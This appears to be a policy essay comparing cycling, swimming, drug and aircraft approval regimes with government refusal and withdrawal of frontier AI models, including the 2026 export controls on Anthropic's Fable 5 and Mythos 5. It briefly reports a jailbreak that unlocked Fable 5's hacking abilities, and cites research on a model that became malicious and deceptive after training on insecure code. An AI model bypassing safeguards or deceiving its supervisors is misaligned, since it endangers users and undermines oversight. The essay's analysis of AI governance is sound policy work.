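Exclusive access to a model could have a time limit, like the one security researchers already use. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Suppose a developer opened a restricted model to its first partners on 1 March, with 90 days of exclusivity. A hospital that applied the same day and waited 30 days for an answer would get the model on 31 March, 60 days before the period ended on 30 May. If the developer could also take the further 90 days that the UCI allows for delivery, the hospital would have to wait until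 the end of June. Deadlines that suit a carbon frame would use up the whole exclusivity period, so the developer of a hosted model should have days rather than months to answer and deliver.

When the time ran out, the developer could admit every applicant that met the criteria, release a guarded version as Anthropic did with Fable, or end the partners' access as well. It would not have to release the model to the public. To keep access limited to the same small group for longer, it would have to publish its reason and get an outside body to agree. Ending the restriction early would also make sense if a model of similar ability became available for download, since the restriction would then mostly keep out people who obey it.

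A developer could give people without access to a model some of what they need by publishing what the model can do, under what conditions and against which kinds of software, while keeping the model and its working attacks private. If a small water company read that a new model could break into a common type of control system, it would know to disconnect its own from the internet that week. Such information is less useful in cycling, where a team gains little from reading how fast a rival's wheel is.

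Such disclosures would need checking, because a company that sells a model has reason to make it sound formidable. RUSI notes that some observers thought the restriction of Mythos was a publicity stunt. An independent evaluator could confirm the claims and judge which details would help attackers more than defenders. The partners could also be required to report any flaw they found in shared software to its maker within a set number of days, so that the water company got the fix in an ordinary update.

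Common rules of this kind could also help developers resist pressure to add a favoured customer or drop an unpopular one, because they could cite a published rule. At present each company negotiates access with the government separately, and RUSI argues that this makes it easier for officials to shape what the company sells.

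## Refusal, withdrawal and appeal

An authority that approves products can also refuse approval, or withdraw it after people have begun to use the product. In cycling, commissaires often make the decision, and they may have only minutes to do so.

### What the UCI can do to a rider

Under Article 1.3.005 of the UCI regulations, commissaires who find an unapproved innovation at the start must refuse to let the rider race with it. The rider can still start after removing or replacing the item. If the commissaires find it during the race, they must expel or disqualify the rider, who has no right to appeal. If nobody acts until after the race, the UCI's disciplinary commission can disqualify the rider, but only after the equipment commission has given its opinion, which is not required when commissaires act on the day.

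The ban on appeals is practical because organisers need a result before the podium ceremony and, in a stage race, before the next morning's start. But it leaves a rider with no remedy if the commissaires wrongly treat an ordinary part as an innovation.

The rule on commercial availability carries a fine of CHF 5,000 to 100,000 on top of any penalty the commissaires impose, but it gives no criteria for setting the amount.

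The UCI can also ban an item itself. In the edition of its guide labelled for September 2027, it accepts no liability for such a decision, even if riders have already raced on the equipment. A manufacturer with unsold stock of the banned part would have to seek help outside the UCI, as one company did in 2025.

### The gear-ratio case

In June 2025 the UCI adopted a test protocol that set the highest gear allowed in selected races at 54 teeth on the front chainring and 11 on the smallest rear sprocket. In this gear, each turn of the pedals turns the rear wheel 54/11 ≈ 4.9 times and moves the bike 10.46 metres. The American company SRAM makes drivetrains whose smallest sprocket has 10 teeth, which with the same chainring moves the bike about 11.5 metres.

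The Belgian Competition Authority (2025) described SRAM as one of the two main suppliers of transmissions to professional road riders, and the only one with no product that met the limit. Teams using SRAM, unlike their rivals, would have had to block the smallest sprocket and race with one gear fewer.

SafeR, a safety body that brings together riders, teams and race organisers but not manufacturers, recommended the test, according to the UCI (2025). It was to take place at the Tour of Guangxi in China from 14 to 19 October. The idea was that a lower top gear might make racing safer by reducing speeds. At 100 pedal turns a minute, the permitted gear gives about 63 km/h and SRAM's about 69 km/h. But a rider can pedal faster, or freewheel downhill in any gear. SRAM argued that nobody had shown a link between higher gears and crashes, according to Cyclingnews' *UCI to appeal SRAM's victory in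 gear ratio restriction case*.

SRAM complained to the Belgian authority, which announced an investigation on 19 September. On 9 October it ordered the UCI to suspend the limit by 13 October, the day before the race. The authority accepted that the UCI may make rules to protect riders, but objected to how it had made this one. It held that, because a technical standard can make a supplier lose customers, the procedure for setting it must be proportionate, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory. It also barred the UCI from imposing any other gear limit until the UCI had followed such a procedure or the authority had decided the full case.

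That order was weak evidence that the UCI had broken the law. *In suspense*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that Belgium sets a very low threshold for interim measures. The authority needs to find only that an infringement is "not manifestly unreasonable" and that there is an urgent risk of serious harm.

On 20 May 2026 the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, dismissed the UCI's appeal entirely. According to the Belgian Competition Authority (2026), the court found that the UCI had failed to justify the gear limit as necessary and proportionate for improving safety. In passages quoted by Norton Rose Fulbright, the law firm that represented SRAM, the court held that consulting manufacturers later would not repair a standard the UCI had already adopted without proper procedure. It also considered it irrelevant that the UCI sells no gears and had nothing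 to gain. On the need to run a test, it noted that accident data already existed from races in which both systems were in use, and that a partly blocked SRAM drivetrain might itself cause crashes and distort the results.

The authority was still investigating the full case in May, and in June the UCI announced that it would go to Belgium's highest court, the Court of Cassation. Cyclingnews reports that the UCI objects to the low threshold and to how little the appeal judges could review. The UCI has set aside €300,000 for the case from SafeR's budget, to which SRAM's own teams contribute.

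The UCI is changing how it writes its rules. Quinlan reports that it will set up technical committees for specialist areas and work more closely with brands on the new Lugano Charter, which underpins the gearing rules and others. That would address part of the court's criticism, provided that manufacturers see drafts early enough to change them.

### Eighteen days in June

The American government withdrew two AI models in 2026 with much less procedure. Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, three days before the government acted, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using the hacking abilities of the restricted Mythos 5.

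Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable and Mythos. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

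Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's less powerful models stayed online.

The letter did not specify the security concern, but officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method unlocked the model's hacking abilities in only one instance. It believed the same method would unlock similar abilities in other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. It also warned that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

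The comparison with GPT-5.5 was Anthropic's best argument, because it was specific and the government could have tested it. Officials might have answered that a bypass is more dangerous in a more capable model. They published no evidence either way, so outsiders could not judge.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the same administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. That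 description gave officials grounds for concern, but it doesn't explain why they acted three days after the launch rather than before.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again in late June, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. MeriTalk reports that the commitments included stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and wider cooperation with the government. In Bove's account, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreak severity.

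A severity score would have been useful on 12 June, when nobody had published a measure of how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. The promise of early access to future models is less clearly related to the flaw in Fable 5. If an authority can switch off a product without saying what would satisfy it, the company has a strong reason to offer more than is needed to fix the problem.

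### GPT-5.6 and the word "licensing"

On 26 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving an order. It received clearance for a broad launch within two weeks, a shorter wait than Anthropic's, but it had no formal decision to challenge.

The Center for American Progress argues that these events, together with the secret August framework, amount to licensing. In its view, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, without explicit authority from Congress. It sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The think tank still wants Congress to let the executive restrict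 a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

The administration says that companies cooperate voluntarily and that it acted on Fable 5 for national security reasons. The June order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement, and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled one out in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the standoff as two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

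From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic could not lawfully serve foreign users without official permission, so "licensing" is an accurate word for its case. OpenAI, by contrast, could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Whether it was free to do so in practice depends on what it expected to happen next. Two weeks earlier, it had watched the government disable a rival's product. The Center for American Progress reasonably infers that this influenced OpenAI, though OpenAI attributed its decision only to the government's request.

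Two cases in one month give developers good reason to ask permission before releasing a frontier model, although they do not establish that every such model now needs it. If every developer asks first, the system can work much like licensing, without any of the protections that a licensing law would contain.

Anthropic agrees with its critics in government that officials should be able to block unsafe models. It wants this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the June order did not fit that description.

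### What a lawful refusal needs

The disputes over bicycles and models turn on the same few protections.

| | UCI refusal of an innovation | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Broad, ending in "the interest of the sport" | None for jailbreaks | None |
| Written reasons | The rule does not mention them | A letter without specifics | None published |
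| Deadline | Six months from a complete file | None | None |
| Route to challenge | No appeal against commissaires | Narrow | No formal decision to challenge |

Published criteria let a developer find out before launch whether its model will pass. The existence of a jailbreak cannot by itself be grounds for refusal, because people have found ways past the safeguards of most models. A usable criterion would depend on how much dangerous ability the jailbreak unlocks, how easily others could repeat it and whether models already on sale offer the same help. An authority could publish the severity level that justifies a refusal while keeping its test questions secret.

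The authority's reasons have to be specific enough for the developer to fix the fault or dispute it. Some details would help attackers, so the authority could give those only to a few named staff and publish a summary. It should also explain why a milder step would not be enough. The Brussels court faulted the UCI for not doing this, and the same question applies to Commerce's action in June. Commerce could have given Anthropic a week to close the bypass, or required it to turn off the affected functions, before cutting off users by nationality.

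A deadline matters because without one an authority can block an application by never deciding on it, and so avoid having to defend a refusal. A frontier developer may replace its model within a few months, so a long wait can harm it as much as a ban.

Finally, someone outside the authority must be able to overturn the decision quickly. SRAM obtained its suspension 20 days after the Belgian authority announced its investigation, and the appeal then took more than seven months. If SRAM had needed to wait for the court, the race would have been long over, and a developer in the same position might have had nothing left worth releasing. The right to sue is therefore of little use unless a judge can suspend the refusal in the meantime.

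Withdrawing a model calls for a slightly different procedure from refusing one. A sudden withdrawal disrupts the work people have built around a model, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used its own. But an attacker could misuse the model before a hearing was over. The usual legal answer is to let the authority act first and justify its decision soon afterwards. American federal courts limit emergency orders made without hearing the other side to 14 days, extendable for good cause. Under a similar limit, the June controls would have expired on the 26th unless a judge had extended them.

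### Free speech and the film censors

American law may require several of these protections anyway. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might treat a law requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, and they favour such approval if courts would uphold it.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, but no Supreme Court decision settles whether an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher consider each part of the product separately. Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. The weights probably are not, because they are machine instructions that no human can read as an argument. The text a model produces is probably protected as its user's speech, much as a corporation's spending can amplify the speech of its members.

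If releasing an AI model involves speech, requiring approval first is a prior restraint under American law, a government restriction on speech before it happens. Outright bans on publication face the strictest test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, over newspapers' right to print a secret history of the Vietnam War, the government had to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage and could not. Licensing schemes face a more lenient test. According to Mark and Scher, courts accept them if they provide clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify a refusal.

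One source of these safeguards is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland system that required cinemas to submit each film to a board of censors before showing it. The Court held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either license the film or go to court to stop it, so the government has to start the lawsuit rather than the cinema owner.

The treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 looks poor compared with these safeguards. The government published no standard for either model, set itself no deadline for a decision, and had no duty to go to court.

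The safeguards may be unnecessary if a rule is neutral about content. For example, a city can require permits for large events in its parks if it applies the same conditions whatever the organisers want to say. Mark and Scher think tests for dangerous behaviour, such as seeking power or deceiving supervisors, might qualify as neutral. But a rule that a model must not explain how to make a pathogen concerns particular content. It would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that few laws meet.

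They think such a rule could survive constitutional review, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group planned an imminent attack on the United States. If the state may restrict lessons in negotiation because they could free resources for violence, it has a stronger case for restricting instructions for a biological weapon. The precedent is harder to apply to loss of control over an AI system, because a court may find that danger too abstract.

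Critics can reply that safety tests will change what models say on other subjects. Training has side effects that developers don't fully understand, and Mark and Scher cite research in which a model trained to write insecure code became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. A developer that adjusted its model to pass a test on weapons might therefore unintentionally change the model's political opinions. This is a serious problem for a law that depends on neutrality, although so far the concern is hypothetical and not based on a court striking down a test.

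Secrecy makes the problem worse. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could privately demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release, and notes that the president has already signed an order against "woke AI". A judge could strike down such a demand in a published rule, but a developer might simply comply if it were made in a confidential conversation before a launch.

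### Who may refuse a model

An American agency also needs authority from Congress. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency must point to clear authorisation before deciding a matter of great economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has general authority over the release of AI models. President Biden used the Defense Production Act for his order on AI, but they reject it as a basis for restricting releases because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence.

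Nine months after their paper, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to remove two models from public use. The order formally restricted only foreigners' access, a more traditional subject for export controls than domestic product safety, but its effect was a domestic recall. A court could reasonably be asked whether Congress clearly authorised that, but few courts could decide the question in 18 days.

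A developer would also have had trouble challenging the decision under ordinary administrative law. Agencies must usually explain their decisions and apply their standards consistently, or a judge can set the decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Anthropic's complaint that GPT-5.5 had the same weakness is the kind of argument this rule is meant for. However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedures and from ordinary review by the courts. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution, but that is usually harder to prove than inconsistency. The power most readily available to officials is therefore one of the hardest to challenge, which may be the best legal reason for a dedicated statute.

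A dedicated statute would bring its own delays. Mark and Scher set out the normal steps for an important new regulation: up to 90 days of White House review, usually 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review for the final version. That comes to as much as

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days,

without counting the time needed to write the rule or answer the comments. Complex rules can stay open for comment for 180 days, which raises the total to 360. Mark and Scher expect that model designs and safety techniques could plausibly advance faster than this process.

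Congress can shorten the process, and Mark and Scher urge it to exempt AI rules from the White House reviews. Agencies can also sometimes skip public comment in an emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, a court let aviation agencies do so for a rule on revoking pilots' licences, even though they issued it in 2003. But without public comment, a company in SRAM's position would lose its chance to object before a rule takes effect. It would be better to set the procedure for refusals in the statute, take public comment once on the kinds of danger and the severity levels, and let the agency update individual tests in weeks.

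They consider the constitutional right to due process a smaller obstacle, but advise regulators to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, a company whose model the authority has approved would have a stronger claim to a hearing than one waiting for its first decision.

### If the authority misses its deadline

The UCI gives itself six months to decide on an innovation, but Article 1.3.004 has no rule for late decisions. Riders may not use an innovation until the UCI approves it, so no answer has the same effect as a refusal. The six months start only when the file is complete, and the UCI can ask for more documents. An inventor can therefore wait much longer than six months without the UCI missing its deadline.

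OpenAI's proposed federal law would do the reverse and let a developer release its model if the government's evaluation was late. American drug law once worked similarly. Under the 1938 act that followed the sulfanilamide deaths, a new drug application normally took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, considered the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still doing so when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval.

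The thalidomide case is strong evidence against letting a dangerous product through because a reviewer has run out of time. It also shows that automatic release at a deadline can push a careful official to use technicalities to gain time. It would be more honest to let her say that she needs another month and why.

Continued hold has the opposite weakness: without a penalty for lateness, reviews will tend to grow longer. An official may lose a career for clearing a dangerous model but rarely gets blamed for the software flaws that a delayed safe model would have helped to fix. An administration could also block a company it disliked by never ruling on its application. If courts treat models as speech, an indefinite hold would probably also fail the *Freedman* test.

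A simple calculation helps to show when waiting is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the unfinished review would have found a reason to refuse, *H* the harm from releasing such a model and *C* the cost of the extra delay. Holding the model makes sense if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If one model in 50 would fail, *p* is 0.02, and the harm has to be more than 50 times the loss from the delay. The harm from helping someone with a pandemic pathogen would easily exceed that. The harm from a jailbreak that gives people what they can already get from another model might not, because *H* includes only the additional harm.

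No agency could estimate these numbers precisely, but they suggest that the default should depend on the model. If a hosted model's early results show nothing alarming, release after a missed deadline is reasonable, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. The safeguards used in the tests should stay on, and the evaluation should continue. The developer should not be allowed to advertise the model as approved when the authority has only missed its deadline.

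The hold should continue by default for models with downloadable weights, since nobody can recall the weights after release, and for hosted models that have already shown a serious danger in testing. In both cases, the developer should be able to ask a judge to order a decision by a fixed date.

American merger law offers a model for the cases in between. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by requesting more information, but once it ends the companies may merge unless the government gets a court to stop them. An AI authority could likewise have 30 days to review a model, with one fixed-length extension if it gave written reasons. It would then have to clear the model or ask a judge to block it. To prevent endless requests for missing documents, it could declare a file incomplete only within the first few days.

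Any of these defaults would work badly if the authority had too few evaluators. Release by default would let untested models through, as OpenAI's plan could, and continuing to hold models would create a queue, which would hurt the largest companies least. Congress could reduce the problem by charging large developers for each review, as the UCI charges manufacturers for approving a frame, and by requiring the authority to spend the money on evaluators.

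## Whether rules made for a sport suit a general-purpose technology

More evaluators would help an authority decide sooner, but approval works in cycling for other reasons too. Riders have agreed to the rules, and they race at announced times in front of officials. A racing bicycle has one purpose, and the UCI can specify what an acceptable one looks like. A mistaken refusal does little damage, and an unapproved bicycle is useless to anyone who wants to win a race. Most of these conditions are weaker or missing for AI. But drug and aircraft regulators also work without some of them, so the lack of one does not rule out approval.

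### Who agreed to the rules, and who is watching

A racing licence binds cyclists to the UCI's rules, but under the UCI's charter for riders, elected athletes represent them on the relevant commissions. Cyclists who dislike the limits on frame tubes can ride outside UCI races. People can't avoid the effects of AI so easily. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer even if they have never used AI.

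Bystanders' lack of consent is a reason for a state to act, since they cannot protect themselves by staying away. Developers may not have agreed to the rules either, but neither had SRAM, the supplier in the Belgian gear-ratio case. A government that regulates people without their individual consent needs a law, published reasons and a court that can check them. A sport can skip some of this with its own members, but the Belgian case suggests it cannot with their suppliers.

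Commissaires know when a race starts and can stand at the finish, whereas people use AI models at all hours, in private, for purposes they don't announce. People also take medicines at home, so drug regulators rely on reports of side effects and on further studies after approval. Companies have less reason to hurry these studies once a product is on sale, and the follow-up is often poor. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further.

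The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse more closely than a drug company can watch the patients who take its drugs. But the developer also sells the model, and its customers may have good reasons for wanting privacy.

### One purpose and a written standard

A product is much easier to test if it is made for a particular job. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation, argues that FDA-style review is best suited to individual applications of AI. For example, a regulator can compare a program's readings of chest X-rays with the patients' later diagnoses. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. For a general model, testers would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which the institute says may be intractable.

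Drug regulators also weigh a product's benefits against its risks. They may approve a cancer drug that damages the heart because the disease would otherwise kill the patient. No comparable calculation exists for weighing a model's help to millions of students against its help to one poisoner.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends an approval gate for foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, because a fault in one can spread to all those products. It also recommends a second gate for critical uses. At the first gate, the authority could test for a few severe dangers whatever the user's purpose. Unlike a drug regulator, which checks both safety and effectiveness, it would not need to check whether the model works well.

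Even a short list of dangers needs a standard for each. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between events that people can list but not assign probabilities to, and events that nobody has thought of. In their example from finance, regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but none included a large enough fall in house prices. Drug regulators, by contrast, have decades of data on liver damage and know how to look for it.

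Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking, at least, is measurable, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or doesn't. That is a good argument for treating a successful attack as evidence of danger, but a failed attack, as in some of the tests of Astra, is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

A standard also need not be complete at the start. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, the American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect and remove medicines only after they had gone on sale. Later laws required approval before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. A first standard for AI could therefore cover hacking and leave out dangers that nobody can yet test for.

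### What a mistaken refusal costs

If the UCI wrongly refuses a frame, the rider uses last year's, the manufacturer loses some sales, and the public loses almost nothing. Wrongly refusing an AI model can do the public more harm. A hospital, for example, may go without a tool that would have found a flaw in its network before an attacker did, and may never learn that the refusal harmed it.

If a regulator refuses to approve a new model, users still have the previous one, so the loss depends on how much better the new model is and how long the refusal lasts. The loss is large when the new model can do something no earlier one could. Regulators also have the most reason to hesitate over such a model, so a cautious regulator will do the most harm when it wrongly refuses the most important models.

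### Developers outside the system

Nobody can win a race on an unapproved frame, even if it is faster than all the others, but an unapproved AI model remains useful wherever people can run it. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the think tank the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that American companies would bear the cost of approval while foreign ones continued to publish models for anyone to download. Carpenter and Ezell share part of this concern, warning that developers may move to countries with weaker rules. They consider international agreement far more important for AI than for medicines.

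A large country has some influence over foreign developers because it can require approval for any model sold to its residents and tell its banks and hospitals to use only approved models. The UCI influences manufacturers in much the same way, through their customers. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing that data-centre operators may notice it. Countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it tightened, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two.

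None of this stops a criminal who has downloaded a model's weights. As with restricted access to Mythos, refusing to approve a model in one country only gains time until a similar model appears elsewhere. The argument for approval is therefore weakest for abilities that downloadable models already have, and stronger for those that only a few closed models have.

### Banning an improvement because it is one

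The UCI's equipment guide says that its regulations "assert the primacy of man over machine". In 1934 the UCI excluded recumbent bicycles, which riders pedal lying back. A cyclist had broken the hour record on one the year before. The recumbent's speed was reason enough to exclude it, because the UCI wanted to compare cyclists. Under the current rules, a new device can count as a technical innovation simply because it improves a rider's performance.

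Swimming applied the same principle much less consistently. In 1999 FINA, the sport's world governing body, approved a full-body suit called the Fastskin (Spurrell, 2026, *Swimming's Flip Turn*). A FINA rule forbade any "device" that aided a swimmer's speed, buoyancy or endurance, but FINA acknowledged that it had no specific rule on swimsuits. Australia's Olympic committee took the approval to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which left it in place.

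In February 2008 Speedo launched the LZR Racer, a $550 suit that squeezed the body into a more streamlined position. It had panels of polyurethane, a plastic that repels water, and it trapped small pockets of air. FINA said it knew of no scientific proof that the suit helped swimmers float. At the Beijing Olympics that summer, swimmers wearing it set 23 of the 25 new world records. Nike let the swimmers it sponsored wear Speedo's suit.

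Other manufacturers responded with suits made entirely of polyurethane, and in March 2009 FINA adopted limits on thickness and buoyancy and banned designs that trapped air during use. In May, FINA (2009) announced that it had reviewed 348 suits from 21 manufacturers. It had approved 202, rejected 10 and told the makers of the other 136 to modify them because of the air-trapping rule.

A month later FINA (2009) relented, explaining that it would need considerable time to develop tests that could establish air trapping "with absolute certainty". It also took account of the suits manufacturers had already produced. It therefore approved suits it had doubts about, and its approved list included the Arena X-Glide and the Adidas Hydrofoil, two of the fastest.

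On 24 July 2009, FINA's member federations voted by 168 to 6 to ban high-tech swimsuits from the following year. The suits were still allowed at the world championships in Rome, where swimmers set 43 world records. Michael Phelps, in a by then outdated LZR Racer, lost the 200 metres freestyle to Paul Biedermann, who wore an X-Glide and had improved by four seconds in a year. Phelps said he looked forward to swimming without the suits.

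Spurrell regards safety as largely a non-issue in swimming, and the closest thing to an injury from the suits was the blisters many swimmers got on their fingers from pulling them on. FINA objected that equipment was deciding races. According to Australasian Leisure Management, FINA's president, Mustapha Larfaoui, had said in March that "the most important factors must be the athletes' preparation" and physical condition.

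The new rules set limits on properties that a laboratory could measure, rather than on an effect that FINA could not prove. FINA (2009) allowed only textile fabric, no thicker than 0.8 mm, with a permeability above 80 litres per square metre per second. It limited the buoyancy of the whole suit to 0.5 newtons. It also banned zips, although a zip alone does not make a suit float. Limits on computing in AI laws work similarly, because regulators can measure computing more easily than danger.

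FINA banned high-tech swimsuits from 2010 but let the records set in them stand. If an AI authority approved a model with downloadable weights despite doubts about its safety, it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, which would be a worse problem than distorted swimming records.

A government cannot refuse a product merely because it works too well. To block a model for proving theorems faster than mathematicians, it would need to show that doing so would reduce a specific harm. Job losses might be such a harm, but there are more direct ways to deal with them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's plan for mass unemployment, which includes wage insurance and larger benefits but does not involve holding models back.

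The UCI now often gives safety as its reason for limiting equipment, but it had to defend the gear limit on those grounds in court, much as a government might.

FINA objected to the speed of polyurethane suits, so no safeguard could have made them acceptable. An improvement in an AI model can also be grounds for refusal, because it can itself be a danger, as the hacking ability of Mythos showed. But if a developer shows that its safeguards keep a hosted model's hacking ability away from criminals, the authority should approve the model however capable it is.

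### Drugs and aircraft as models for AI

Politicians and developers compare AI with products whose failures can kill people. In May 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that models should go through a process and be released to the public after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his template.

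Drug approval combines compulsory tests with a power to refuse, and Carpenter and Ezell explain why the two work better together. Because the FDA can refuse a drug, it can decide how companies test it, and they test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also have reason to keep the agency's trust, since much of their future profit depends on drugs they have yet to submit. Frontier developers would have an even stronger reason to keep a regulator's trust, because they release new models so often.

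Aircraft certification is closer to the UCI's system. Mark and Scher distinguish the FAA's type certificate, which approves a design, from its production certificate, which allows a company to manufacture copies. An airliner, like a frontier model, has many interacting parts, but engineers can calculate the forces on a wing and load a test wing until it breaks. They have no comparable way to find out how far people can push a model before its safeguards fail.

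Mark and Scher also describe nuclear licensing, in which a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The AI equivalent would be permission before a large training run as well as before release. One reason to consider this, from Carpenter and Ezell, is that someone might steal an unreleased model and use it, while a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much risk.

Their paper sets out the conditions that make approval workable for drugs, most of which frontier AI met poorly in 2024.

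| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A known molecule | Weak, because tools, instructions and weights change |
| Identifiable makers | A sponsor registers each drug before human trials | Good for the largest developers, weak for those who modify their models |
| Tests for known harms | Long experience with liver and heart damage, for example | Usable for hacking, but methods for loss of control are missing |
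| A regulator that sees the tests | Companies must submit trial results | Partial, and mostly voluntary in the United States |
| A regulator that sees development | Secret development is difficult | Partial, with notice of large training runs in Europe |
| Control of unapproved products | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers help | Weak for downloadable models |

Testing and access have improved most since 2024. Government institutes now have experience testing models before release, and some independent evaluators work inside developers' offices. There has been much less progress in defining the product or controlling unapproved models. An approval rule limited to hacking is therefore easier to defend than it was in 2024, but a general rule still lacks much of what drug regulators rely on. *Certified Safe* favours approval but lists three urgent tasks, and four others for governments to pursue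 before they apply it to frontier models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute adds a condition, recommending that governments fund an AI regulator at least as well as regulators of aviation and nuclear power. When the institute published its paper, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the country's nuclear regulator had about £90 million and 700 staff. The institute also wants the regulator to deal with developers throughout development. A regulator that first sees a model 30 days before release has little time to learn what to test.

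### Objections to approval

Castro's most practical objection is delay. Companies often develop models in months, whereas he says the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. A review that long would be absurd for AI, but the proposed reviews are much shorter. According to Just Security, an early draft of the president's June order allowed 90 days, which the final version cut to 30.

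The length matters more than the existence of a delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the usefulness of the best available model doubles every six months. If each model reaches the public *d* months late, the public has this share of the usefulness it would otherwise have had:

2^(−*d*/6)

A one-month review leaves the public with about 89 per cent, a three-month review with 71 per cent, and a five-year review with 0.1 per cent. This assumes that reviews delay releases without slowing work on later models. They might slow it somewhat, because developers learn from customers and use their payments to fund research.

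Approval may also protect large companies from new competitors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which supports approval, accepts that the cost could favour existing firms and suggests lighter requirements for small firms with few users. When Anthropic proposed its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance. The framework exempts smaller developers, which partly answers that charge. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, so a regulator might find it convenient for a few developers to dominate.

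Established companies may also welcome a rule that hurts their rivals most. Speedo's LZR Racer had started the race to make polyurethane suits. But after FINA confirmed its ban, Speedo blamed "100% non-permeable buoyant wetsuits" for casting a shadow over swimming, according to Swimming World.

An industry can also gain too much influence over its regulator, especially when it employs most of the experts. The Boeing 737 MAX shows this risk in aircraft certification. The FAA certified it as a variant of an older design and delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after new software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. Supporters of AI approval can reasonably reply that the failure shows why testers need to be independent, but they cannot assume that certification will make them independent.

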